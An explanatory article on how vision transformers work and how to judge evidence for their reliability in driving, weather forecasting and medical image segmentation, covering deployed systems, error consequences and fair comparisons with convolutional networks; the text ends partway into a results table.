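# Vision transformers in driving, weather forecasting and medical segmentation: how to judge the evidence for their safety and reliability

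## What a vision transformer is and how it processes an image

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence every other. Researchers adapted the design from the transformer, a network introduced in 2017 to translate text. At that time, the standard tool for images was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over a picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a nearly unmodified transformer could match or beat the best CNNs at classifying photographs, provided it had enough training data.

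The "image" can be any data on a grid. Variants of the network locate vehicles and pedestrians from a car's cameras, forecast the weather from gridded maps of the atmosphere, and outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans. A mistake in any of these tasks can injure someone. All three variants process their input in broadly the same way. They turn patches into lists of numbers, mix information between the lists over many layers, and use a final component to turn the result into boxes, outlines or a forecast.

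### Patches and tokens

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 across and 14 down. In general, an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches of side $P$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. Each of the 196 patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network puts these numbers into one list and multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights. The result is a token, the list of numbers that represents the patch from then on.

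In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, a token is also 768 numbers long, so this step need not discard any detail. The network can therefore detect details smaller than a patch, but its later layers compare patches with each other, not individual pixels.

How much of a scene one patch covers depends on the sensor. If a car's camera has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and about 106 metres away appears 16 pixels high and perhaps five wide. One token can represent the whole person, but about two-thirds of the pixel values behind it come from the surroundings. If a patch boundary runs through the pedestrian, the person is split between two or more tokens.

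In a medical scan, each patch is a cube of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. If voxels are one millimetre across, a patch with 16 voxels a side contains 4,096 of them, and a round lesion five millimetres in diameter fills about 65, or less than 2%. Some segmentation networks use much smaller patches. *A Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes Swin UNETR, a network for outlining structures in scans, as starting from patches of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels, so the same lesion would span two or three patches in each direction.

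Patches in weather models cover much larger areas. *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents a forecasting network that covers the globe with a quarter-degree grid of 1,440 by 721 points. Its patches are four cells wide, or one degree, and can contain the eye of a tropical cyclone. One degree is about 111 km at the equator, but only half that from east to west at 60 degrees of latitude.

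The tokens do not yet record where their patches came from. Self-attention, the next operation, does not by itself account for the patches' order, so shuffling the patches would only shuffle the results. The network therefore adds a position embedding, another learned list of numbers, to each token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues numbered the patches in a single sequence, without specifying rows and columns. The network learned the rows and columns during training, and patches near one another ended up with similar position embeddings.

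### Self-attention

At this stage a token contains information about its own patch only. Self-attention updates it with a weighted mix of all the tokens. To do so the network multiplies each token by three learned matrices, producing a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights. Values are what the network mixes. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$, and the keys and values likewise in $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

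$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for each pair of query and key, and a high score means a good match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training becomes unstable. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so the weights are positive and each row of weights adds up to one.

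This example uses invented numbers to show how attention works with three tokens. Patch A shows a pedestrian's torso, patch B shows the legs and patch C shows some sky. Each key has four numbers, so $\sqrt{d}=2$. Token A has the query (2, 0, 0, 2).

| Token | Key | A's query × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (torso) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (10, 0) |
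| B (legs) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 10) |
| C (sky) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

The output for A is 0.245 × (10, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5) = (2.9, 7.1). Most of it comes from the legs and very little from the sky. The network computes the outputs for B and C in the same way, using their own queries, then adds each output to its original token.

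A real network runs several such operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relationships. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. The heads and this small network together make up one transformer layer, and ViT-Base has twelve such layers.

Attention weights describe how the model mixed information at one step, but they don't explain its decision. When the weights are plotted over an image, the bright areas are not necessarily the reason for the decision. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews evidence for this from language tasks, where researchers substituted very different attention weights and the model's prediction hardly changed.

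Full attention requires a lot of computation because the number of scores is the square of the number of tokens. Three tokens need nine scores, and 196 tokens need 196² = 38,416, in every head of every layer. Doubling the width and height of the photograph gives four times as many tokens (784) and sixteen times as many scores (614,656). A car with six cameras of 1,600 by 800 pixels would produce 30,000 tokens and 900 million scores. Smaller patches capture finer detail but increase the number of tokens and scores in the same way.

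### From tokens to an answer

The head, which is different from an attention head, converts the final tokens into the model's output. To classify photographs, Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra class token in front of the 196 patch tokens. It corresponds to no patch but collects information from all of them, and a small output layer turns it into a score for each category. Detection, segmentation and forecasting require outputs for every location, so they use different heads.

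BEVFormer (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a driving network that combines images from several cameras into one map of the surroundings seen from above, an approach known as bird's-eye-view (BEV) perception. Two heads take that map as input. The detection head outputs a three-dimensional box and a velocity for each object, and the other head marks which parts of the map are road, lane or vehicle.

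A segmentation head has to produce predictions for individual voxels from coarse tokens. Swin UNETR does this with a decoder that enlarges the grid in stages and, at each stage, adds finer detail from earlier layers through shortcuts called skip connections. In the version that *Exploring Automated Contouring Across Institutional Boundaries* (2024) applied to CT scans of mice, the last layer computes a number between 0 and 1 for each voxel, and a cut-off turns those numbers into an outline.

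A forecasting network can use a very simple head. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes Aurora, a weather network whose head has one linear layer for each weather variable. According to *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025), that layer turns 1,024 numbers into 16, one for each cell in a four-by-four patch of the grid. Together, the patches form a map of the atmosphere six hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, Aurora takes its own forecast as the next input, so errors can build up from step to step. To limit such errors, Bi and colleagues trained four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and covered a week in seven 24-hour steps instead of 28 six-hour ones.

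### How it differs from a convolutional network

A convolutional filter is a small block of weights, for instance 3 × 3 pixels across three colours, or 27 weights. The network slides it over the whole picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network uses the same few weights at every location, so an object that moves across the picture produces the same response in a new place. It also explains that distant parts of the image are combined only after many layers, as each layer widens the area that a single output depends on.

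In a plain ViT, any patch can influence any other in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance over which each attention head combines information. In the lowest layers, some heads spanned most of the image, while others stayed local, much like early convolutional filters.

A CNN thus has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. These assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases, are mostly true of photographs, and the network doesn't have to learn them. A ViT has far fewer, so it has to learn more from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, they scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size. When trained on about 300 million images, the transformers scored higher than the CNNs. This need for data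 also matters in medicine, because few hospitals have anything close to 300 million labelled scans.

### Windowed transformers

The cost of full attention rules out the plain design for many large inputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, addressed this by computing attention only inside small windows. For a grid of $h$ by $w$ tokens, each $C$ numbers long, they give the cost of full attention as

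$$4hwC^2 + 2(hw)^2C$$

and the cost with windows of $M$ by $M$ tokens as

$$4hwC^2 + 2M^2hwC$$

Swin computes attention within fixed-size windows, so the number of attention scores grows in proportion to the token count rather than to its square. It divides a 224 × 224-pixel image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens. Full attention would need about 9.8 million scores for each head, while windows of 7 × 7 tokens need about 154,000, a 64th as many.

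Every second layer shifts the windows by half their width, so that tokens on either side of an old boundary can exchange information. Between stages, the network merges each group of 2 × 2 tokens into one. This shrinks the grid from 56 tokens a side to 28, then 14, then 7, when a single window covers the whole image. Distant parts of the image still exchange information, but later and at a coarser scale than in a plain ViT.

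Weather networks depend heavily on this reduction in computation. Pangu-Weather has 8 × 360 × 181 tokens, over half a million, and full attention between them would require about 272 billion scores per head. It instead uses windows of at most 144 tokens. Swin adds a learned correction to each score based on how far apart two patches are, which assumes that a pattern means much the same anywhere in a photograph. Because temperature and wind vary with latitude and height, Bi and colleagues designed Pangu-Weather to learn separate corrections for different latitudes and heights. Aurora also uses windows, but it drops Swin's relative corrections and, as *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) reports, relies on position information tied to absolute location.

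### Hybrids

A hybrid model combines convolutional and transformer parts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried one that fed the transformer the output of a CNN instead of raw patches. The hybrid did slightly better than the pure transformer when the networks were small, but no better when they were large.

BEVFormer follows the same order. Its backbone, a CNN called ResNet-101, turns each camera image into features, and six transformer layers then combine the features from all the cameras. The transformer starts from a grid of learned queries, one for each square of ground around the car. For each square, it places points at several heights above the ground, uses the known geometry of the cameras to find where those points appear in each image, and samples features only near those positions. This is attention between two different sets, ground squares and camera features, and it avoids comparing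 every square with every feature. Another attention step uses the features computed for the grid a moment earlier, corrected for the car's movement, which helps estimate how fast other objects are moving.

Medical networks often reverse the order. Swin UNETR has a windowed transformer at the input end and a convolutional decoder at the output end, so *Transforming medical imaging with Transformers?* (2022) classes it as a hybrid. According to *From Convolution to Transformer* (2026), the transformer captures the wider context and the convolutional parts capture local detail. This division makes sense because drawing an accurate outline requires both.

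However, a network is not necessarily a hybrid because its technical description mentions a "convolution". Many programs cut and project patches with a convolution whose step equals its width, as *Investigating Inductive Biases for Machine Learning Emulation of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2026) does for an atmospheric transformer. The arithmetic is identical to the patch step above, so this use of convolution does not make the network a hybrid.

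### Pretraining and distribution shift

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before training it on the task itself. The second round, called fine-tuning, is usually shorter and uses less data. Transformers need a lot of training data, and pretraining is the usual way to meet that need.

In driving and other robotics, developers can start with a network pretrained on general photographs from the internet and fine-tune it on their own recordings. In medicine, *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) describes a Swin transformer that an earlier team had pretrained on 5,050 public CT images. The pretraining tasks, such as filling in missing regions or predicting how far an image had been rotated, didn't require people to outline anything in the images. Bodnar and colleagues pretrained Aurora on more than a million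 hours of atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves and other tasks.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained under and those it is used in. It occurs, for example, when a perception network trained on dry streets in daylight is used on a foggy night, or when a hospital replaces the scanner that produced a segmentation network's training images.

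In weather forecasting, the shift can come from the input data even when the weather is ordinary. FengWu, another transformer, was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. A live forecast has to start from an operational analysis, which is a forecasting centre's daily estimate of the current atmosphere. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) notes that the operational version of FengWu was therefore trained further on such analyses from 2017 to 2021. The published version without that step has the same architecture but different weights, so test results for one version may not apply to the other.

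## Find out whether a deployed system contains a vision transformer

FengWu's two versions share an architecture, but often a product shares only a name, or the label "AI", with the model that researchers tested. Car makers, weather agencies and hospitals apply that label to convolutional networks, graph networks and transformers, and a software update can replace one with another. Evidence about patches and attention is of little use for assessing a product that has neither, so an assessor starts by finding out what the version in use contains.

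A network counts as a vision transformer if it represents patches of an image, or cells of a grid, as tokens and mixes them by attention, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. It still counts if its attention covers only small windows. Findings about cutting raw pixels into patches may not carry over to a hybrid whose convolutional backbone processes the images before any attention takes place.

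The reliability of the answer also depends on who supplied it. Below, "documented" means the developer or operator has described the layers of the version in question. "Partly documented" means they have described only some components, or a related version. "Inferred" means outsiders have worked it out from a sister model, a diagram or a press release.

### Driving

At *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team, gave an unusually detailed account of how the company's network combined images from eight cameras. A RegNet, a type of convolutional network, extracted features from each image at several resolutions. Another component, BiFPN, passed information between the resolutions. A transformer then merged the features from all the cameras into a single view from above.

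As in BEVFormer, each position on a grid around the car had its own query, which could collect evidence from any camera that showed that patch of road. Karpathy explained that a fixed geometric projection wasn't enough because the road may slope or another car may block the view, so the useful evidence is elsewhere in the image. A single vehicle could also span five of the eight cameras, with none showing all of it.

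The 2021 network is therefore a hybrid too. Karpathy used the term "self-attention", although the attention ran between the map and the images.

In the 2022 network, according to Stephen's *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained*, RegNet and BiFPN again processed the images before an attention module combined them. The output was now three-dimensional. The network estimated whether each small cube of space was occupied and how whatever occupied it was moving. It could therefore detect an overturned truck as an obstacle even if it had no category for overturned trucks. Elluswamy (2023), speaking for Tesla's Autopilot team at a computer vision conference, called the backbone interchangeable, gave RegNets as an example and described a large transformer block after it. Another transformer predicted lanes one token at a time, as a language model predicts text.

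Tesla has since changed the system and disclosed less about it. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, described a single network that takes in camera images and other sensor data and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. He mentioned a giant ViT only as the naive way to build one. He estimated that thirty seconds of video and other inputs could come to two billion tokens. Full attention over that many tokens would need 4 × 10¹⁸ scores per head in every layer, so some form of compression is unavoidable, but he didn't specify which. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, spoke of "one giant neural network" and again named no layers. The hybrid design is documented for 2021 to 2023, so attributing it to the cars now on the road is a guess.

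The phrase "end-to-end", which Tesla (2025) used for version 14.2 of its driving software, doesn't indicate whether a system contains a vision transformer. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, who points out that the phrase describes a training strategy. Developers can train a convolutional network, a transformer or a mixture of the two end to end.

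Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has described the main components of its driving system, but not the types of layer inside them. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and learned features. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rarer situations from camera images, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A "world decoder" then uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. The cars run smaller models that Waymo trained to imitate these large ones. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same three components, also without layer types.

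Gemini is a transformer, so the VLM almost certainly uses attention, though Waymo hasn't explained how the model converts camera images into tokens. Much less is known about the sensor fusion encoder, which matters most when someone appears from behind a parked car because Waymo built it for fast reactions. A reporter at Understanding AI has made an informed guess that the encoder resembles MoST, a 2024 research design from Waymo that represents each object in a scene by a learned list of numbers.

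A company's research papers can also give a false impression of what it has deployed. Waymo published EMMA, a driving model built on Gemini, but its researchers listed weak spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements among the obstacles to deployment. EMMA is evidence of what Waymo has tried, but its test results don't measure how Waymo's taxis perform.

Understanding AI describes the product of Wayve, a British driving-software supplier, as a single transformer-based model for the whole driving task. That description leaves open whether a ViT or a convolutional network processes the images. Wayve's own diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it. A car maker considering such a system should ask the supplier which image encoder it uses, where in the model attention begins and which software version the answer applies to.

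### Weather

Weather agencies publish much more about their models than driving companies do. Pangu-Weather and Aurora are easy to classify because their developers described both as windowed transformers.

FourCastNet, from the chip company NVIDIA, is harder to classify. The original version turns patches of the globe into tokens, as a ViT does. It then uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the grid of tokens as a sum of waves, multiplies the waves by learned weights and transforms the result back. Every token can still influence every other, but the network has no attention step that compares queries with keys. So tests for faults at patch boundaries apply to FourCastNet, but tests that manipulate attention don't. Later versions use transforms designed for a sphere, so the version number matters here too.

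GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, is a graph neural network, not a vision transformer. It transfers weather data from a grid to a mesh of points around the globe and passes messages along the connections between them. Small learned networks compute the messages, and each point adds up those it receives without weighting them by attention.

The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) mixes the two approaches. Its developer is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting centre. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe three parts:

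1. An attention-based graph network gathers data from a grid with a spacing of about a quarter of a degree onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points.
2. A transformer with 16 layers mixes those points by sliding-window attention.
3. Another graph network returns the result to the fine grid.

The middle part of AIFS meets both conditions, since its tokens are grid cells and attention mixes them. However, AIFS has no square patches. Each token combines roughly 13 of the fine grid's about 542,000 points through learned connections. A fault caused by hard patch edges in Pangu-Weather may not occur in AIFS, and an assessor would have to test for it separately.

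AIFS is also the clearest case of a transformer in operational forecasting in late 2026. ECMWF began running the single-forecast version operationally on 25 February 2025. The ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts at a time, followed on 1 July, running alongside the physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF upgraded both to version 2 on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues confirm in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the core architecture of the single-forecast version did not change, so the earlier description still holds. The ensemble version gained extra connections in its decoder and a new training objective.

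On the same day in May, ECMWF stopped running Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. It had run all four daily as experiments, to verify their forecasts and compare them with AIFS. The claim that ECMWF's use of Pangu-Weather proves operational trust is therefore out of date, and it was overstated even before May.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three AI systems on 17 December 2025. AIGFS makes single forecasts, and AIGEFS makes an ensemble of 31 forecasts. HGEFS combines that ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one, for a total of 62 forecasts, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

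NOAA's AI forecasts very probably come from graph networks, so their record can't count for or against vision transformers. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) lists changes to the training that took effect on 27 July but doesn't give the model's architecture. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe AIGFS as a fine-tuned Google model. NOAA traces AIGFS, AIGEFS and HGEFS to its Project EAGLE, and it names GraphCast, a graph network, as the source of the weights for that project's global ensemble.

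Operational use is less certain in China, where the evidence comes from a trial. The Star's *Huawei's AI weather model among top performers in China tests* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the China Meteorological Administration was testing more than a dozen AI models, including Pangu-Weather, and planned to give the best ones priority for use in provincial bureaus. Bouchet (2025) lists two more government models, AICON from Germany's weather service and Bris from Norway's, but a list of developers doesn't show what architecture the models have or whether they are in operational use.

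An inventory of weather models should also record where each one gets its starting data. AIFS starts from the analysis produced by ECMWF's physics-based system. Clare and colleagues found that the analysis from a new version of that system raised AIFS version 1's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%, although AIFS itself had not changed. Fine-tuning AIFS on the new analyses fixed this, except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic. ECMWF (2026) aims to upgrade the physics-based system again in the second quarter of 2027, which is a sensible time to repeat the check.

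### Medicine

In medicine, research models are easy to classify, unlike commercial products. UNETR and Swin UNETR, for example, are both hybrids with a vision transformer as the encoder. UNETR cuts a scan into cubes, typically 16 voxels a side, and passes them through a plain ViT. This turns a block of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels into only 216 tokens, so a convolutional decoder has to restore the detail.

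Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever object a user indicates with a click or a box. Its encoder is a ViT that divides a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches. MedSAM is a version retrained on medical images. Both work in two dimensions, so they process a CT scan slice by slice, and nothing in the network makes the outlines on neighbouring slices agree. Segment Anything 2 added a memory for video, and medical researchers have adapted it to treat successive slices as video frames.

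The main convolutional alternative is nnU-Net, which automatically sets its depth, input size and training settings to suit a dataset. The "patches" in its documentation are large crops of the scan, sized to fit in a computer's memory, and the network doesn't turn them into tokens. TotalSegmentator, a widely used tool for outlining anatomy in CT scans, is built on nnU-Net, so a hospital that uses it is relying on a convolutional network.

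Ansari, Faraji and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 studies from 2021 to 2026 in *A survey of transformer-based architectures in medical image analysis*. They found incomplete release of code and weights, and too little clinical evaluation. Both gaps make it hard to match a published model to a product used in a clinic.

For a product sold in the United States, the public document to check is usually the 510(k) summary, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the summary mentions only "deep learning", the product could contain a ViT, a convolutional network or both. Through 2025, the US regulator's list of AI-enabled devices included the company, the device and the decision date, but not the architecture. A hospital therefore has to read the summary for each product and, if it is vague, get a written answer from the manufacturer.

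### From a network error to an injury

The architecture matters to a patient or pedestrian only if an error gets past every safeguard between the network and the person. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car starts braking 0.3 seconds after the network detects the person, and slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops about 12 metres short. If the network detects the person one second late, the car hits them at 18 km/h, and a delay of 1.5 seconds raises the impact speed to 40 km/h.

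If the vision network in a modular system misses a person, it gives the planner no box or occupied space at that spot to brake for. Lidar or radar may still detect the person, and Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks the planned path. Memory can also help. Tesla's 2021 network stored features about every 27 milliseconds to keep track of road users who were briefly hidden, but this works only if the network detected something earlier.

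Tesla's current system relies on cameras, and the driver is the last safeguard in a supervised car. Elluswamy's 2026 talk included a night-time recording in which the car got close to a pedestrian walking a dog and the person in the car intervened. He didn't establish whether the network had failed to detect the pedestrian or had chosen a poor path. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas can operate with nobody inside to intervene. Each car has two chips that run copies of the networks and check each other. This protects against a chip failure, but if one copy of a network fails to detect a person in a dark image, the other will tend to fail too.

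The consequences of a missed storm warning take hours or days to develop. Moldovan and colleagues found that the pre-operational AIFS forecast too much light rain and too few falls of more than 10 millimetres. A forecaster who relied on it might expect an ordinary wet day and issue no flood warning, so people might stay overnight at a riverside campsite.

The training objective is a more likely cause of the blurring than attention. ECMWF trained the model to minimise mean-squared error, which penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the model put it and once where it occurred. Forecasting light rain over both places scores better. Moldovan and colleagues also point to the model's coarse grid. NOAA's AIGFS had a similar blurring problem, and the National Weather Service replaced its mean-squared-error objective partly to reduce it. AIGFS is probably a graph network. If so, two different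 architectures had the same fault, which suggests that the training objective caused it.

Several safeguards can still lead to a warning when an AI forecast smooths out extreme rain. Physics-based models run alongside AIFS and AIGFS, and ensembles can show a small chance of extreme rain that a single forecast leaves out. For storms in the next few hours, US forecasters also have the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, an hourly regional model that entered service in November 2026. CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026) describes how it supports the forecasters who issue warnings and the local emergency managers who act on them. Radar and rain gauges provide a late check. The National Weather Service has also published scores for its three AI systems since June 2026, as announced in its *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*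 (2026), but these help only with later storms. The safeguards are not fully independent, because AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model start from the same analysis, and an error in it can affect both forecasts.

In radiotherapy, the planning software treats the outline as the true position of the tumour. If a round tumour is 30 millimetres across, an outline that is 2 millimetres too small all the way round leaves out 35% of its volume. Planners add a margin around the target, mainly to allow for movement and positioning, and this may make up for the error. If it doesn't, the edge of the tumour receives too little radiation and the cancer may return. If the outline of a healthy organ leaves out part of the organ, the software may direct a harmful dose through that part.

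The main safeguard is the clinician who corrects and approves the outlines, often followed by a colleague's review. A physicist then checks the dose, but the software calculates the dose to each organ from the same outlines, so a plan based on a wrong outline can still look excellent. Scans before each treatment session confirm the patient's position, but not that the original outline was right. Most of the protection therefore depends on a person looking carefully at the images before the first treatment, when a plausible outline is already on the screen.

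| System | Use in late 2026 | Architecture | Documentation | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021–2023 networks | Replaced by an end-to-end network | Hybrid: convolutional backbone, then transformer | Documented | Missed road user; collision if the driver doesn't react |
| Tesla, current network | Supervised cars and robotaxis | One network, layers undisclosed | Inferred | As above, with no driver to react in a robotaxi |
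| Waymo | Driverless taxis | Sensor fusion encoder, VLM and decoder; layers undisclosed | Partly documented | Collision if other sensors and path checks also fail |
| Wayve | Driving software for car makers | Transformer-based; image encoder undisclosed | Inferred | Missed road user |
| AIFS Single | Operational at ECMWF | Graph encoder and decoder around a windowed transformer | Documented | Missed or late warning |
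| AIFS ENS | Operational at ECMWF | Related design with a revised decoder | Partly documented | Wrong estimate of the chance of severe weather |
| AIGFS and AIGEFS | Operational at NOAA | Very probably graph networks derived from GraphCast | Partly documented | Missed or late warning |
| HGEFS | Operational at NOAA | AIGEFS combined with a physics-based ensemble | Partly documented | Wrong estimate of the chance of severe weather |
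| Pangu-Weather | Dropped by ECMWF; on trial in China in June 2025 | Windowed transformer | Documented | Missed warning where forecasters rely on it |
| Aurora | Dropped by ECMWF | Windowed transformer | Documented | Missed warning where forecasters rely on it |
| FourCastNet (original) | Dropped by ECMWF | Patches with Fourier mixing; not a ViT | Documented | Missed warning where forecasters rely on it |
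| GraphCast | Dropped by ECMWF; source of weights for NOAA's EAGLE ensemble | Graph network; not a ViT | Documented | Missed warning where forecasters rely on it |
| UNETR and Swin UNETR | Research models | Hybrid: transformer encoder, convolutional decoder | Documented | Wrong dose if staff miss a bad outline |
| Segment Anything and MedSAM | Research models | ViT encoder with a prompt-driven decoder | Documented | Outlines that disagree between slices; wrong dose if uncorrected |
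| nnU-Net | Research and tools such as TotalSegmentator | Convolutional; not a ViT | Documented | Wrong dose if staff miss a bad outline |
| Contouring product described only as "deep learning" | Depends on the product | Unknown | Inferred at best | Wrong dose, with no way to tell which published tests apply |

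## Compare transformers and convolutional networks on equal terms

When researchers train vision transformers and convolutional networks of similar size on the same data and with equal care, each does better on some tests. Pretraining and training method often make a bigger difference than the choice between attention and convolution. So if a supplier offers its use of a vision transformer as a reason to trust its product, published comparisons don't support that general claim.

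### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two networks rarely differ in architecture alone. Any other difference that could explain the result is a confound, and most problems come from differences in pretraining data, model size, data augmentation and tuning effort.

A network can score better because of its pretraining data rather than its architecture. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) criticise a study that pretrained its transformers on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the ImageNet photograph collection, but trained its CNNs from scratch on the standard version. The transformers' better scores may have come from the extra photographs.

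Model size causes a similar problem. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, point out that earlier researchers had compared a CNN of about 25 million weights with a ViT of about 86 million. Matching the number of weights doesn't fully solve this, because two networks with the same number can need very different amounts of computation. Pinto and colleagues describe two ViTs with just over 300 million weights each. The one with 16-pixel patches needs about 61 billion operations per image, and the one with 32-pixel patches needs about 15 billion.

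Augmentation means altering the training images, for instance by distorting their colours or pasting part of one image onto another. A network trained on images altered by pasting will probably make fewer errors when an attacker puts a sticker in the scene, whatever its architecture.

Tuning effort is the hardest confound for readers to detect. Researchers tend to spend longer tuning their own design than the older one they compare it with. This usually favours transformers, because they are newer, but it can also work against them. *Towards Reliable Pediatric Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) attributes its transformers' worse performance than a CNN partly to a shortage of training data and partly to its "preliminary exploration" of transformer designs.

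Researchers can control for all this in two reasonable ways, which can give different answers. The first is to train both networks with an identical recipe, meaning the same augmentation, training length and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). But a recipe that suits one network may work badly for the other. When Bai and colleagues used a typical CNN recipe to train a transformer to resist attacks, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%. The second is to give each network its own best recipe, which Pinto and colleagues prefer for this reason. This comparison is more useful to somebody choosing a product, provided both networks get the same computing budget, but it can't show that attention caused the difference. To show that, researchers have to change or remove one component at a time.

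### The dispute over ImageNet

The argument about robustness began with tests on photographs. Paul and Chen (2021) reported in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* that a ViT correctly classified 28.1% of ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult pictures. This was 4.3 times the score of a comparable CNN with similar pretraining.

Bai and colleagues compared a transformer of 22 million weights with a CNN of 25 million. Both scored about 77% on ordinary photographs. When the researchers attacked the images with small textured patches, the transformer, which had trained with strong augmentation, got 47.7% right, and the CNN, which had trained with none, got 19.7%. After training with two of the same augmentations, the CNN reached 52.4%. The transformer also seemed better at resisting changes too small for people to see, but both networks scored 40.3% after the researchers replaced one mathematical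 function in the CNN with the smoother version that transformers use.

The transformer still scored 9 points higher on ImageNet-A and did better on blurred, noisy and restyled pictures, which Bai and colleagues credited to self-attention. A year later, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* that attention wasn't necessary for this robustness. They built CNNs without attention that cut the image into patches, used larger filters and had fewer activation and normalisation layers. These networks were as robust as transformers or more so.

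Pinto and colleagues tested a newer CNN, ConvNeXt, against ViT and Swin after the same pretraining and found "no clear winner". ConvNeXt depended least on the image background. When they replaced an object's texture with another object's, the large ViT was right 47% of the time and the smaller Swin 27%, with every CNN in between. These two transformers therefore differed more from each other than from any of the CNNs. Both families also relied on shortcuts. When each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a photograph of a vehicle, and either was enough to give the answer, the networks learned the digit and made almost no use of the vehicle.

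By the end of 2022, most of the original gap had closed. However, these tests all used single photographs, so they did not measure whether a network could keep a car on the road.

### Driving: a matched test in a simulator

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) compares small driving networks in a closed-loop test, in which the network's steering changes what it sees next. The test used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into new camera views as the simulated car moves. Each network received a camera image and produced steering and throttle commands.

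The networks in the main comparison trained on 14 recordings from a single set of conditions: a rural road on a dry summer day, with other cars about. Mallak and Maalouf then varied five factors:

- the scene (rural or urban)
- the season
- the weather (dry, rain or snow)
- the time (day or night)
- the other road users (cars or animals).

They changed one, two or three factors at once and ran 100 episodes in each new environment, with the same routes and random seeds for every network. An episode was a success if the car completed 200 simulator steps without a failure that ended the episode.

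Averaged over the unfamiliar conditions, the ViT succeeded in 57.2% of episodes, the CNN in 40.4%, and a simple fully connected network, which has neither filters nor attention, in 36.9%. The table gives the results by the number of changed factors. In the last three rows, a frozen network that others had pretrained on huge image collections turns each camera image into features, and a small ViT learns to drive from them.

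| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Mean success | Time per decision |
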